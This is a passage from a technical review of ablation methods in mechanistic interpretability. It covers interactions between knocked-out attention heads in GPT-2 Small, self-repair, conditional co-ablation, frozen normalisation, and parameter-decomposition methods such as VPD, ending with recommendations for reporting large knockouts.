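$$I=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\delta_M^\top\,\nabla^2\Psi(z'+s\delta_M+t\delta_B)\,\delta_B\;ds\,dt,$$

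and therefore

$$|I|\le\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|,$$

where the maximum runs over the parallelogram that the two displacements span. The second derivative $\nabla^2\Psi$ measures the curvature of the later computation. If the score is the product of two coordinates, and the displacements move one coordinate each by 1, the interaction is 1. If each moves by 3, it is 9. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero at any distance.

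More distant replacements thus allow larger interactions but don't guarantee them. When the team gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads towards their replacement values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also ranked all heads by the effect of removing each from a normal run, and again by the effect of restoring each in a corrupted run. The two effects differ by exactly $I$. On IOI, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 with ABC prompts, which contain three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with ABC prompts was 0.15.

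Part of the extra interaction is real, so close replacements are not better in every respect. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so replacing the output of heads that detect repetition changes little. With this replacement, all four Induction heads in the circuit would drop out of the top 26 in the ranking by removal. One of them, head 5 in layer 5, ranks second with ABC prompts.

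### All heads, or only the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues knocked out IOI heads on 1,000 prompts, each paired with an ABC donor that used the same template. They replaced the heads at every token position and let the MLP blocks respond.

| Ablated heads | Fall in logit difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.68 ± 0.15 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 ± 0.08 |

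Ablating the whole set does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this is true on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so treating the circuit and the other heads as two components gives a cross-interaction of $-2.52$.

Knocking out all 144 heads causes the least disturbance of the three knockouts, at least at the final position. As in the earlier example with a single donor, both prompts end in "to", so the final residual stream is the same as the donor's. The MLP blocks at that position don't need replacing, because they receive the same inputs as on the ABC prompt. Neither "Mary" nor "John" occurs in the donor, so the logit difference should average about zero. The fall of 3.68 is therefore roughly the intact model's entire logit difference,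 and no unnatural state at the final position contributes to it.

Ablating the circuit alone takes the average to about $3.68-4.75=-1.07$, so on average the model now gives "John" the higher score. This overshoot also makes the cross-interaction negative, because the two partial effects sum to 6.19 but the joint effect can't average much more than 3.68.

It is unclear why the other 118 heads favour "John". They may normally favour names that occur often, with the circuit overriding them on IOI prompts, in which case the $-2.52$ reflects a real division of labour. Or they may favour "John" only because the circuit heads now insert information about three unrelated names, which contradicts the names that the other heads still read. Both explanations would produce the same three numbers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't test which is right. To distinguish them, one could check whether the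 same heads favour repeated names in ordinary text where the circuit is inactive.

### Self-repair

Self-repair, or the Hydra effect, is a real interaction that hides the damage from an ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured it in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), using zero ablation on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts came from one template, and the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

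| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 Backup Name Movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks nearly dispensable while the other is present. Ablating both does almost twice the damage that the single effects predict.

Removing the Name Movers takes away their direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference, and other heads compensate. The eight documented backups raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the remaining 133 heads, which include the Negative Name Movers, go from $-0.77$ to $+0.39$. The documented backups thus supply slightly less than half of the compensation.

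Gong and colleagues report three results that favour repair over disturbance as the explanation for the backups' behaviour. First, after removing the Name Movers, they froze the backups at their intact outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Second, they scaled the Name Movers down in steps of 25%. The damage from ablating a backup rose steadily from the first step, which would be unexpected if the backups responded only to an extreme state. Third, they reran the ablations with the layer normalisation fixed at its intact scale. The backups kept about 81% of the increase in their effect, so rescaling accounts for only around a fifth of it.

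The backups don't all behave alike, however. Using ABC donors, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers have about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the Name Movers are present. Head 2 of layer 11 changed most clearly. Ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model, but lowers it by 0.24 once the Name Movers are gone. The effect of ablating one Negative Name Mover also reverses, from raising the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model to lowering it by 0.27 once the Name Movers are gone. Some of what looks like backup is therefore opposition that weakens when there is less to oppose, as the dose account of self-repair predicts.

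Single-head ablation can miss most of a head's influence in such a network. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover, during a run on the ABC prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing the same head from a normal run lowers it by only 0.294.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the comparison into a search method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The researcher supplies a set $S$ of components to remove, such as the three Name Movers. For every other head $u$, the method measures how much ablating $u$ changes the output before and after the removal of $S$:

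$$\text{score}(u)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{p}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\operatorname{Var}_{p}\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits after each ablation, and the variance is over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the variance unchanged, as it should, because such a shift doesn't change the model's predictions.

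The change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all cross-interactions that link it to some part of $S$. CoAx measures that sum without computing the individual terms, and needs only two ablated runs per head plus one with $S$ removed. The score uses the size of the change in the output, so it doesn't require specifying the right answer.

They tested whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give an AUC of about 0.5.

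| Replacement rule | Single ablation | CoAx |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian noise with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The agreement among the four rules is reassuring because they disturb the network in different ways. Under resampling, each replaced head received an activation from a random prompt and token position, so nothing made the inserted values consistent with one another. But the experiment replaced at most four heads at a time, so it doesn't show that the rules would still agree if a hundred were replaced.

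The labels are also not fully independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads, using only the intact model's attention patterns and direct contributions. On this set, CoAx reached an AUC of 0.983 and single ablation 0.444. In the main test, however, only four of CoAx's top eight heads were documented backups. A much simpler score, based on how closely a head's output size rises and falls with those of the Name Movers in the intact model, reached an AUC of 0.93.

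Evidence from other removed sets is weaker. Across 12 tests with four types of set, the team froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The average rank correlation between this contribution and the CoAx score was 0.123.

### The most damaging knockout

If a method finds backups, removing the heads it selects should have a similar effect to removing the documented backups. For each ranking, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers together with eight heads from that ranking, then compared the result with removing the Name Movers and the eight documented backups. The distance in the table is the average absolute difference between the logit differences under the two knockouts.

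| Eight heads removed with the Name Movers | IOI accuracy | Distance from documented knockout | KL from documented knockout | KL from intact model on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 71.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Top eight by CoAx | 77.9% | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| CoAx ranks 9 to 16 | 55.2% | 2.03 | 1.38 | 0.86 |
| Top eight by a gradient method (AtP* GradDrop) | 18.0% | 2.70 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
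| Random heads | Not reported | 1.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Ablating the set chosen by the gradient method damages task performance most, but the set contains none of the documented backup components, and the resulting logit difference is the farthest from that of the documented knockout. The amount of damage is therefore a poor criterion for choosing which components belong together.

In the earlier table, removing the Name Movers alone lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. Removing the Name Movers and eight heads that did nothing would therefore leave the logit difference about 1.02 away from the documented knockout, so the CoAx set's distance of 0.99 is weak evidence that it resembles the backups. Its KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads, is better evidence.

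### Interaction across layers

Backup heads usually sit in later layers than the heads they replace. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, separates effects within a layer from effects between layers. Ablating a component here means editing its output weights so that it can no longer write in chosen directions, then running the network normally.

The baseline prediction subtracts from the score the direct contribution of what the ablated components wrote in those directions in the intact run. Its error is exactly the sum of one term for each edited layer and a cross-layer remainder. If the edits touch two layers, the remainder is the negative of the pair cross-interaction between them, and it also equals a double integral of a second derivative.

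Khemais measured both parts in five small four-layer transformers trained on a synthetic look-up task. The measurements covered 18 ablated sets that spanned several layers, with 80 pairs of inputs for each. The median size of the total error was 0.30 logits. The median was 0.31 for the within-layer terms and 0.59 for the cross-layer remainder, so the two often partly cancelled. In the most extreme case reported, the median was 3.85 for the within-layer terms and 0.11 for the total error.

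In the same paper, Khemais also studies IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Only three of the five circuits found there contained both a head and an MLP block. In those three, the interaction between the first such pair was 7%, 12% and 33% of the combined size of the two single effects. A rule that predicts the interaction's sign from the sum of the single effects worked in two cases and failed in the third. Khemais expects no simple rule to exist, because the sign depends on how the earlier disturbance travels through the layers in between and how the later component responds to it.

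Theoretical bounds don't yet help much in telling a real interaction from an artefact. Such a bound could be built partly from a limit on how strongly an attention head responds to a change at one earlier token. Khemais derived such a limit, and it held at all 12 places tested in Qwen. The tighter version was 12 to 111 times the measured response, and the version that uses only the model's weights was typically about 170,000 times the measured response. Multiplying such limits over many layers would probably give a bound too large to rule out any interaction.

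### Which controls rule out disturbance?

The most common control is a random set of the same size. Gong and colleagues found that random sets of eleven heads had nearly additive effects, unlike the Name Movers and their backups. But most random heads do little on IOI, so replacing them changes the output less, and small changes leave room for only small interactions. The random sets would therefore probably look additive even if the interaction among the eleven chosen heads came entirely from disturbance.

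Random sets also become less useful as controls as the ablated set grows. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, so any two sets of 118 share at least 92. A random control for a full circuit test therefore ablates mostly the same heads as the test itself.

A more convincing control matches the amount of disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triplets of heads for the 16 most similar to the Name Movers in damage to the task, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. They then reran CoAx, removing each of these triplets instead of the Name Movers. On new prompts, the AUC for the documented backups averaged 0.40, compared with about 0.94 when the Name Movers were removed. A disturbance of roughly the same size doesn't bring out the backups, so the effect depends on which heads are removed.

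They matched the change in the output, not the length of the change in the residual stream. Adding noise of equal length is another possible control, but it is weak on its own. The interaction depends on $\delta_M^\top\nabla^2\Psi\,\delta_B$, so two displacements of the same length can interact strongly or not at all, depending on their directions. A random direction may miss the ones that later layers respond to. If random noise does as much damage as the ablation, that is a warning sign of an artefact. If it does much less, the ablation may still have caused a more specific disturbance.

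Running the ablated model on unrelated text checks for general damage. In the knockout table, removing the documented backups barely changes the model's predictions on such text (a KL divergence of 0.09), while removing the CoAx heads ranked 9 to 16 changes them much more (0.86). The task damage from removing these lower-ranked heads is therefore hard to attribute to a loss of IOI backups. A good result on unrelated text is less informative, because an inserted name can contradict the rest of an IOI prompt but do no harm in a paragraph without names.

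Agreement between replacement rules is most useful when the rules have different flaws. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested pairs of early MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small on the Greater-Than task, using prompts whose starting year ended in 01 as the reference set. They measured performance as the average logit of the valid year endings minus the average logit of the invalid ones.

| MLP blocks (counting from 0) | Cross-interaction, mean ablation | Cross-interaction, resampling |
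|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

All six signs agree between the two rules. The negative ones fit an earlier description of these blocks as a chain in which each relies on those before it. The positive ones suggest that block 2 partly duplicates blocks 1 and 3, which tests of single blocks would miss. However, both rules use the same reference set, and each donor differs from its prompt only in the two digits of the year, so the displacements are probably small. This makes serious disturbance less likely, but also the agreement less surprising.

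### Flags for unusual activations

A researcher can also check whether the altered activations look natural. *reward-lens* includes an automatic check of this kind, based on the Mahalanobis distance. For an activation $h$, with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance of natural activations, the distance is

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)} .$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation $h$ lies from the average activation, in units of the natural spread in each direction. The library flags activations for which this distance is large.

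The difficulty is choosing the threshold. For a single normally distributed number, a distance above 2 occurs only about 4.6% of the time. In $d$ dimensions, the squared distance of an ordinary Gaussian activation averages $d$, because each direction contributes 1 on average, so the distance is close to $\sqrt d$. With ten dimensions, about 95% of ordinary activations lie beyond 2. The reward models in the library's experiments have a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so an ordinary Gaussian activation would lie at about 64, give or take 0.7, and a threshold of 2 would flag practically every one.

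A distance threshold near 65.6 would flag only 1% of ordinary Gaussian activations, but it would be insensitive to a change along one direction. Natural variation in the other 4,095 directions dominates the distance, so such a change would have to reach about 15 standard deviations before a typical activation crossed the threshold.

The flag also misses mean ablation. The average activation has a distance of zero, so a check for large distances alone won't catch it, even though ordinary activations in 4,096 dimensions almost never come near the centre. A useful flag would also need a lower limit, and both limits should be based on the distances of natural activations that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so $\sqrt d$ is only a rough guide.

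$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. An estimate from fewer than 4,097 activations has no inverse, and the library's experiments have only about 695 preference pairs per model, which would supply about 1,390 activations. With so few, the researcher has to regularise the estimate, and the distances depend partly on the method used.

*reward-lens* then labels a distant activation harmless if the ablation has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. This doesn't separate artefacts from real effects, because ablating an important component should also have a large effect. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

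Checking each component separately has two further drawbacks in a joint ablation. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per head, an ordinary run of GPT-2 Small would trigger 1.4 flags on average across its 144 heads. The check would also miss heads whose values are individually ordinary but contradict each other. Treating all the heads' outputs as one long vector would expose combinations that break the usual correlations between heads. That vector has 9,216 numbers at each token position, so a typical one would lie at a distance of about 96 if the outputs were Gaussian, and estimating its covariance would take well over 9,000 natural activations.

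## Which corrections keep a large knockout interpretable?

Controls can reveal that a knockout disturbed the network, but they don't reduce the disturbance. Researchers can reduce it by changing the inserted values, training the intervention to stay close to natural activations, or removing parts that the network was trained to work without.

### Sampling what the retained components allow

Conditional resampling is designed to avoid contradictions between the ablated set $S$ and the retained components $R$. The experimenter draws the replacement from the values that $S$ takes when the retained components have their current activations:

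$$A'_S\sim p\big(A_S\mid A_R=A_R(x)\big).$$

The replacement and the retained activations then form a combination that occurs naturally. Li and Janson note that even for images, where the idea was first used, researchers usually cannot obtain the exact distribution and approximate it, for instance with a generative model.

The method fails when the retained components already reveal what the experimenter wants to remove. Given the retained activations, the original value and the replacement are independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared distance is

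$$\mathbb{E}\lVert A'_S-A_S\rVert^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(A_S\mid A_R)\big].$$

If $R$ determines $S$, this variance is zero and the sample restores the original value. The measured damage is then zero even if the model's answer depends entirely on the ablated component. Li and Janson expect near-determinism inside a network. In a transformer, the determinism is exact if $R$ includes the starting vectors at every token position, because they determine every later activation. Resampling all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small this way would therefore change nothing.

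Conditioning on fewer components helps, but slowly. Suppose sixteen components each carry the same signal plus independent noise of equal variance, and everything is Gaussian. If the experimenter resamples $k$ of them given the other $16-k$, the correlation between the redrawn signal and the original one is

$$\frac{16-k}{17-k}.$$

The value is 0.94 for one component, 0.89 for eight and 0.80 for twelve. It reaches zero only when all sixteen are ablated, which makes conditional resampling the same as resampling from one donor. For smaller sets, the method measures what information the ablated components add to what the others carry. This is a reasonable way to study redundancy, but a component can add no information beyond the others and still be the one that the network uses.

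Counterfactual ablation with ABC donors conditions much more coarsely, on the prompt's template but not its names, so the ablated components still conflict somewhat with the retained ones about the names. One-donor resampling and jointly optimised constants also leave some conflict with the retained components, while making the ablated ones consistent with each other.

### Holding the normalisation scale fixed

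Removing many components changes the length of the residual stream vector, and layer normalisation then amplifies or weakens everything that is left. A simple correction is to save each normalisation step's scale $\sigma$ from the intact run and reuse it in the ablated run. For GPT-2 Small, which has 25 normalisation steps, this takes one extra run and 25 saved numbers per token position.

In the constructed example, the twenty constant heads together supply half of a shared offset of 20, and an intact component writes a signal of 2 at right angles to that offset. The table shows what later components receive.

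| Run | Offset | Signal | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 1 |
| All twenty heads zeroed, scale recomputed | 0.981 | 0.196 | 1 |
| All twenty heads zeroed, scale frozen | 0.498 | 0.0995 | 0.507 |

Freezing the scale $\sigma$ keeps the signal at its original strength and makes the loss of the offset visible. It also makes normalisation linear, so if the experimenter freezes the final normalisation, the direct effects of several components on the logits add up exactly. Any remaining interaction must then arise in an earlier normalisation, an attention head or an MLP block.

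The correction has a drawback that grows with the number of ablated components. Real layer normalisation always produces a vector of standard length (before its learned scaling), but here later components receive one about half as long. No input can produce such a vector, so the correction replaces one unnatural state with another. The difference is small when only a few heads are missing, but with a hundred missing it could be large enough to stop neurons from firing or flatten attention patterns.

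Freezing the scale also hides any effect a component has through it. For example, if a head makes the model less confident by increasing the norm of the residual stream, removing the head while the scale is frozen won't reveal that effect. The saved scale also comes from the intact run on the same input, so it can carry a little information about that input into a knockout that is meant to remove it.

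The evidence so far concerns small sets of heads, as in Gong and colleagues' test of the IOI backups with the scale frozen, and may not hold when most heads are knocked out. A run with frozen normalisation is therefore more useful alongside the ordinary run than in place of it. The difference between their results is an estimate of how much the rescaling matters for that knockout.

### Training the intervention to stay near natural activations

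Grant and colleagues use a penalty called the Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss to reduce the divergence caused by distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps a variable's value between two runs. DAS starts with a hypothesis about the variables that the network computes. It learns an invertible matrix $W$ that is supposed to give each variable its own coordinates. With $D$ selecting the coordinates of one variable, the altered activation is

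$$\hat h=W^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,W h_{\text{target}}+D\,W h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

The network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts $W$ until the swap produces the answer the hypothesis predicts. This objective does not require $\hat h$ to resemble a natural activation.

The CL loss adds that requirement. Suppose that after the swap, one variable should have the value $u$ and another the value $w$. Grant and colleagues collect natural activations from inputs where the variables really do have those values and average them. The average, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, is the target for the altered activation:

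$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}=\frac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2-\frac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert}.$$

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises $\epsilon\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}$, where $\epsilon$ weights the penalty.

They tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, using an existing experiment with Boundless DAS. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. With small values of $\epsilon$, the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations fell, while the swaps still produced the predicted answers about as often as before.

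A modified version compares only the coordinates that belong to the variables. It computes the same loss between each variable's part of $\hat h$ and the corresponding part of $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, then sums over the variables. This version works without the behavioural loss, so $W$ can be trained without checking the network's answers.

Grant and colleagues tested the modified CL loss on synthetic activations. Two coordinates formed a grid with two values on one axis and five on the other, which gave ten classes. They added noise, correlations and 16 irrelevant coordinates, then trained a small network to predict the class. Along the two meaningful coordinates, the swapped activations were 0.032 away from the natural ones with the behavioural loss and 0.007 away with the modified CL loss. The swaps worked more than 99% of the time with both losses, including on classes held out of training.

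The accuracy of the swaps differed more when the classes were divided into a dense and a sparse group, with training on one and testing on the other, and the CL loss did better. Across runs, lower divergence in training went with higher accuracy on the other group and accounted for 73% of the variance. This is the best evidence that reducing divergence has some practical value, but it comes from a setting with two known variables and a network built for the purpose.

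Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In Liu and Chen's tests with planted pathways, successes that relied on the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. The target is also an average, so if the natural activations form a ring, it lies in the empty middle.

Each of these experiments alters one activation vector rather than ablating a large set of components, and extending the method takes more than adding vectors. For a swap from "Mary" to "Susan", there are natural prompts with the desired value, but an ablation should leave no information about the name, and no IOI prompt produces that state. An experimenter could average over ABC prompts instead, but for a single head that average is the replacement value Wang and colleagues use. With a hundred components, the target would also have to specify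 which activations occur together, and averaging each component separately loses that information.

A similar penalty could help when fitting constants for optimal ablation by discouraging values far outside a component's normal range, such as the 2 that switched on the silent unit in the earlier example. This is untested, and a strong penalty on unnatural combinations would have the same problem as conditional resampling.

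### Retraining with parts missing

Later layers process a replacement value incorrectly partly because they were never trained to treat it as "missing". Researchers who study input features have addressed this with remove-and-retrain tests. They replace the features under test with a neutral value throughout the training data, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The neutral value is no longer off-distribution for the retrained model because it appeared many times in training.

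Li and Janson object that retraining generally changes the model the researcher wanted to explain. Suppose the data contain two copies of a useful feature and the original model uses only the first. If a researcher removes the first copy and retrains, the new model will learn to use the second and may lose no accuracy. The result correctly shows that the feature is replaceable, but the original model depended completely on the first copy. The problem is worse for internal components, since the remaining layers can learn to do the missing computation.

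The number of training runs also rises quickly, because each ablated set needs its own. Plotting the damage for ten set sizes requires retraining ten models, and comparing each with twenty random sets requires retraining two hundred more.

Dropout avoids the repeated training by setting randomly chosen components to zero at each step of a single training run. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation then accurately measures the effect of deleting components. But dropout also trains the model to cope with losing any component. Li and Janson expect this to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell where each computation happens.

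Ordinary dropout would also fail to prepare a model for most large knockouts. If training drops each of 144 heads with a probability of 10%, it removes about 14 at a time on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. A circuit test that removes 118 heads is almost 29 standard deviations above that average. To prepare the model for knockouts of every size, training would have to vary the dropout rate from nearly zero to nearly one, which would make the pressure towards redundancy even stronger.

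### Parts learned under random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reverse the approach. They leave the network's weights unchanged and train a division of those weights into parts, choosing the parts so that most of them can be removed on any given input. The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents,

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_cV_c^\top ,$$

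where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors. Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

A small auxiliary network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent has an importance of 0 on input $x$ if an experimenter can remove any fraction of it without changing the output. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

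$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1).$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength. At an importance of 0.4, its strength can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and at 0, anywhere from 0% to 100%. The masks vary independently, so each training step partially knocks out the low-importance subcomponents by different amounts.

The loss has four terms. The first keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The second compares the network's output under random masks with its original output. Masking every matrix at once makes that comparison noisy, so the third term repeats it with one matrix masked at a time. The fourth penalises high importance values, because otherwise the method could assign high importance to every subcomponent and remove nothing.

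The random masks serve the same purpose as dropout without changing the network that the researcher wants to explain. They also handle constant offsets sensibly. Fully removing a subcomponent sets its output to zero, which is zero ablation of a learned part. But if later layers rely on a constant that the subcomponent supplies, removing it changes the network's output on every input, so training should give it high importance everywhere and it will stay in place.

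Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose true parts are known. One network compresses 5 inputs, only a few of them active at a time, into 2 numbers and then reconstructs them. Given 20 subcomponents, the method used 5 and left the others close to zero. Each of the five matched one column of the true weight matrix, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. The method did equally well on a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 numbers. It also correctly split the input weights of a network that computes 102 simple functions with only 51 neurons spread over three layers. These results show that the method can find the right parts when they exist, but not how it behaves on a language model.

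### Why every combination has to work

Requiring the network to work under many different masks is stricter than requiring it to work after one large knockout. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with an absurd decomposition. It has one subcomponent for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and is the only one counted as important there. One more subcomponent makes the sum equal to the real weights. Removing all the unimportant subcomponents leaves the right output on every training input, but the subcomponents form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works.

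The decomposition fails when an experimenter keeps some of the supposedly unimportant parts, because those parts interfere. The stricter test also counts two parts as important if they cancel each other out, although removing both together is harmless.

Explanations also become easier to combine. If one set of components explains the answer on one input and a second set explains the answer on another, their union should work on both. Ordinary circuits don't guarantee this, because adding components to a circuit can lower its score.

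### What random masks miss

Bushnaq and colleagues found that random masks gave misleadingly good results on larger networks. A simple calculation shows why they can. Suppose $n$ unimportant parts each push a logit up or down by a tiny amount $e$, and the pushes cancel. Random masks leave an error with a typical size of $e\sqrt{n/12}$. An adversary who removes all the downward pushes and keeps the upward ones causes an error of $en/2$, which is larger by a factor of

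$$\sqrt{3n}.$$

With about 9,800 unimportant parts, that factor is 171. If each part pushes the logit by 0.001, random masks move it by about 0.03 and the adversary moves it by 4.9. Sampling more random masks hardly helps, because almost all of them contain a balanced mixture.

Random sampling also practically never removes all the unimportant parts completely, as an ordinary knockout does by setting their masks to zero. Each unimportant part keeps half its strength on average, and the chance that even a hundred independent masks are all below 0.1 is $10^{-100}$.

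The successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible. The optimiser starts from some values $r_c$ and repeatedly moves them in the direction that increases the difference from the original output, keeping each between 0 and 1. It can alter only the parts that the method classifies as unimportant. VPD also varies how many matrices its random masks cover, from one to all, so training includes small and large knockouts.

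Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD divided 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of these were important at a given token position. The table shows the model's loss in nats per token under several masks. The last column shows what share of the original training run the model needed to reach the same loss.

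| Mask | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| All subcomponents with zero importance removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All subcomponents with importance up to 0.5 removed | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing everything with zero importance takes out about 98% of the active subcomponents at each position, but the typical probability of the correct token falls by only about a fifth. That is a small drop for so large a knockout. The increase in loss is still nearly twice that under random masks, and the last column shows that a small increase can represent most of what a model learned during training.

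The adversarial results are worse. When the same masks were used for a batch of 128 text sequences, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The masks from the 320-step run therefore caused large-scale spoofing, because together their supposedly harmless removals made the model confidently wrong.

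Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition could be considerably more robust, but they don't want it to be robust to every possible mask. A network can contain many inactive circuits that each add a little random noise. This noise normally cancels, but an unrestricted adversary could choose masks that make it add up, as in the calculation above, even if the decomposition were correct. So during evaluation they make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, which tends to expose systematic faults rather than accidents of a single input. They have no exact rule for how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that the ablations a researcher is likely to perform should not break the model.

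They also compared VPD with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate MLP blocks using a few active features. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and trained the transcoders to preserve the model's final output. Each transcoder read either the intact residual stream or the one altered by earlier replacements. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 to 0.32 when training and testing used the same arrangement, but by 1.6 to 3.5 when the arrangements differed, because they had learned to compensate for one particular pattern of errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under either arrangement, so it was much more dependable, though less accurate than the best transcoders tested in the arrangement they were trained on. Constants fitted to one ablated set may fail on another for a reason similar to the one that made the transcoders fail.

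VPD is not yet a general correction for joint ablation. It covers removing unimportant parts, as in a circuit test, but gives no assurance about removing important ones to see what breaks. In the attention layers its parts usually span several heads, so it can't correct a knockout of heads chosen in advance. The parts also vary between training runs. Across random seeds, the best matches between whole subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. VPD also takes a lot of compute, since the eight layers of the network that estimates importance contain about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the model it analyses.

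### Reporting a knockout of k components

No correction removes every disturbance, so a report on a large knockout, such as one involving the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, should show how much the result depends on the method.

1. State the replacement rule and the reference set exactly. For a mean, this includes the number of prompts and whether the average is separate for each template and token position. For resampling, it includes whether all heads share a donor. The report should also say which positions the experimenter ablated, whether the MLP blocks could respond, and whether the normalisation was frozen. If the constants were fitted, readers need the fitted values and the components' natural ranges.

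2. Plot the damage against the number of ablated heads, for instance at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 26. At each size below 26, draw about twenty random subsets of the circuit and show their spread, because the result can depend on which heads go first. Plot the KL divergence alongside the logit difference, and mark the sum of the single-head effects. If the claim is that the other 118 heads are unnecessary, they need a curve of their own. Random subsets of those heads are a cheap version of the stricter test in parameter decomposition, since every subset should be harmless if none of the heads matters.

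3. Add matched random sets at every size. They should have the same mix of layers and component types as the selected heads and cause a similar change in the output on unrelated text. With 99 such sets, a selected set that does more damage than all of them has a rank that would occur by chance once in a hundred times. For very large sets, which overlap too much to serve as controls, it is better to compare the retained circuit with random retained circuits of the same size.

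4. Repeat the curves with a second rule that has different weaknesses. Mean ablation and one-donor resampling are a better pair than zero and mean ablation, which both remove all variation. If the two curves separate beyond eight heads, the report should give both values for larger sets and not choose the more convenient one.

For the 26 heads, this comes to about 1,400 different knockouts. With 1,000 prompts, that means 1.4 million runs of the model, which is practical for GPT-2 Small. For a much larger model, a researcher can use fewer prompts and fewer random sets but should keep several sizes and both rules.

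For any intervention, Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the altered activations diverge in directions that affect later computation, and testing whether the result changes with the context. On IOI, researchers could test this by repeating the largest knockout with new templates and with the order of the names reversed.
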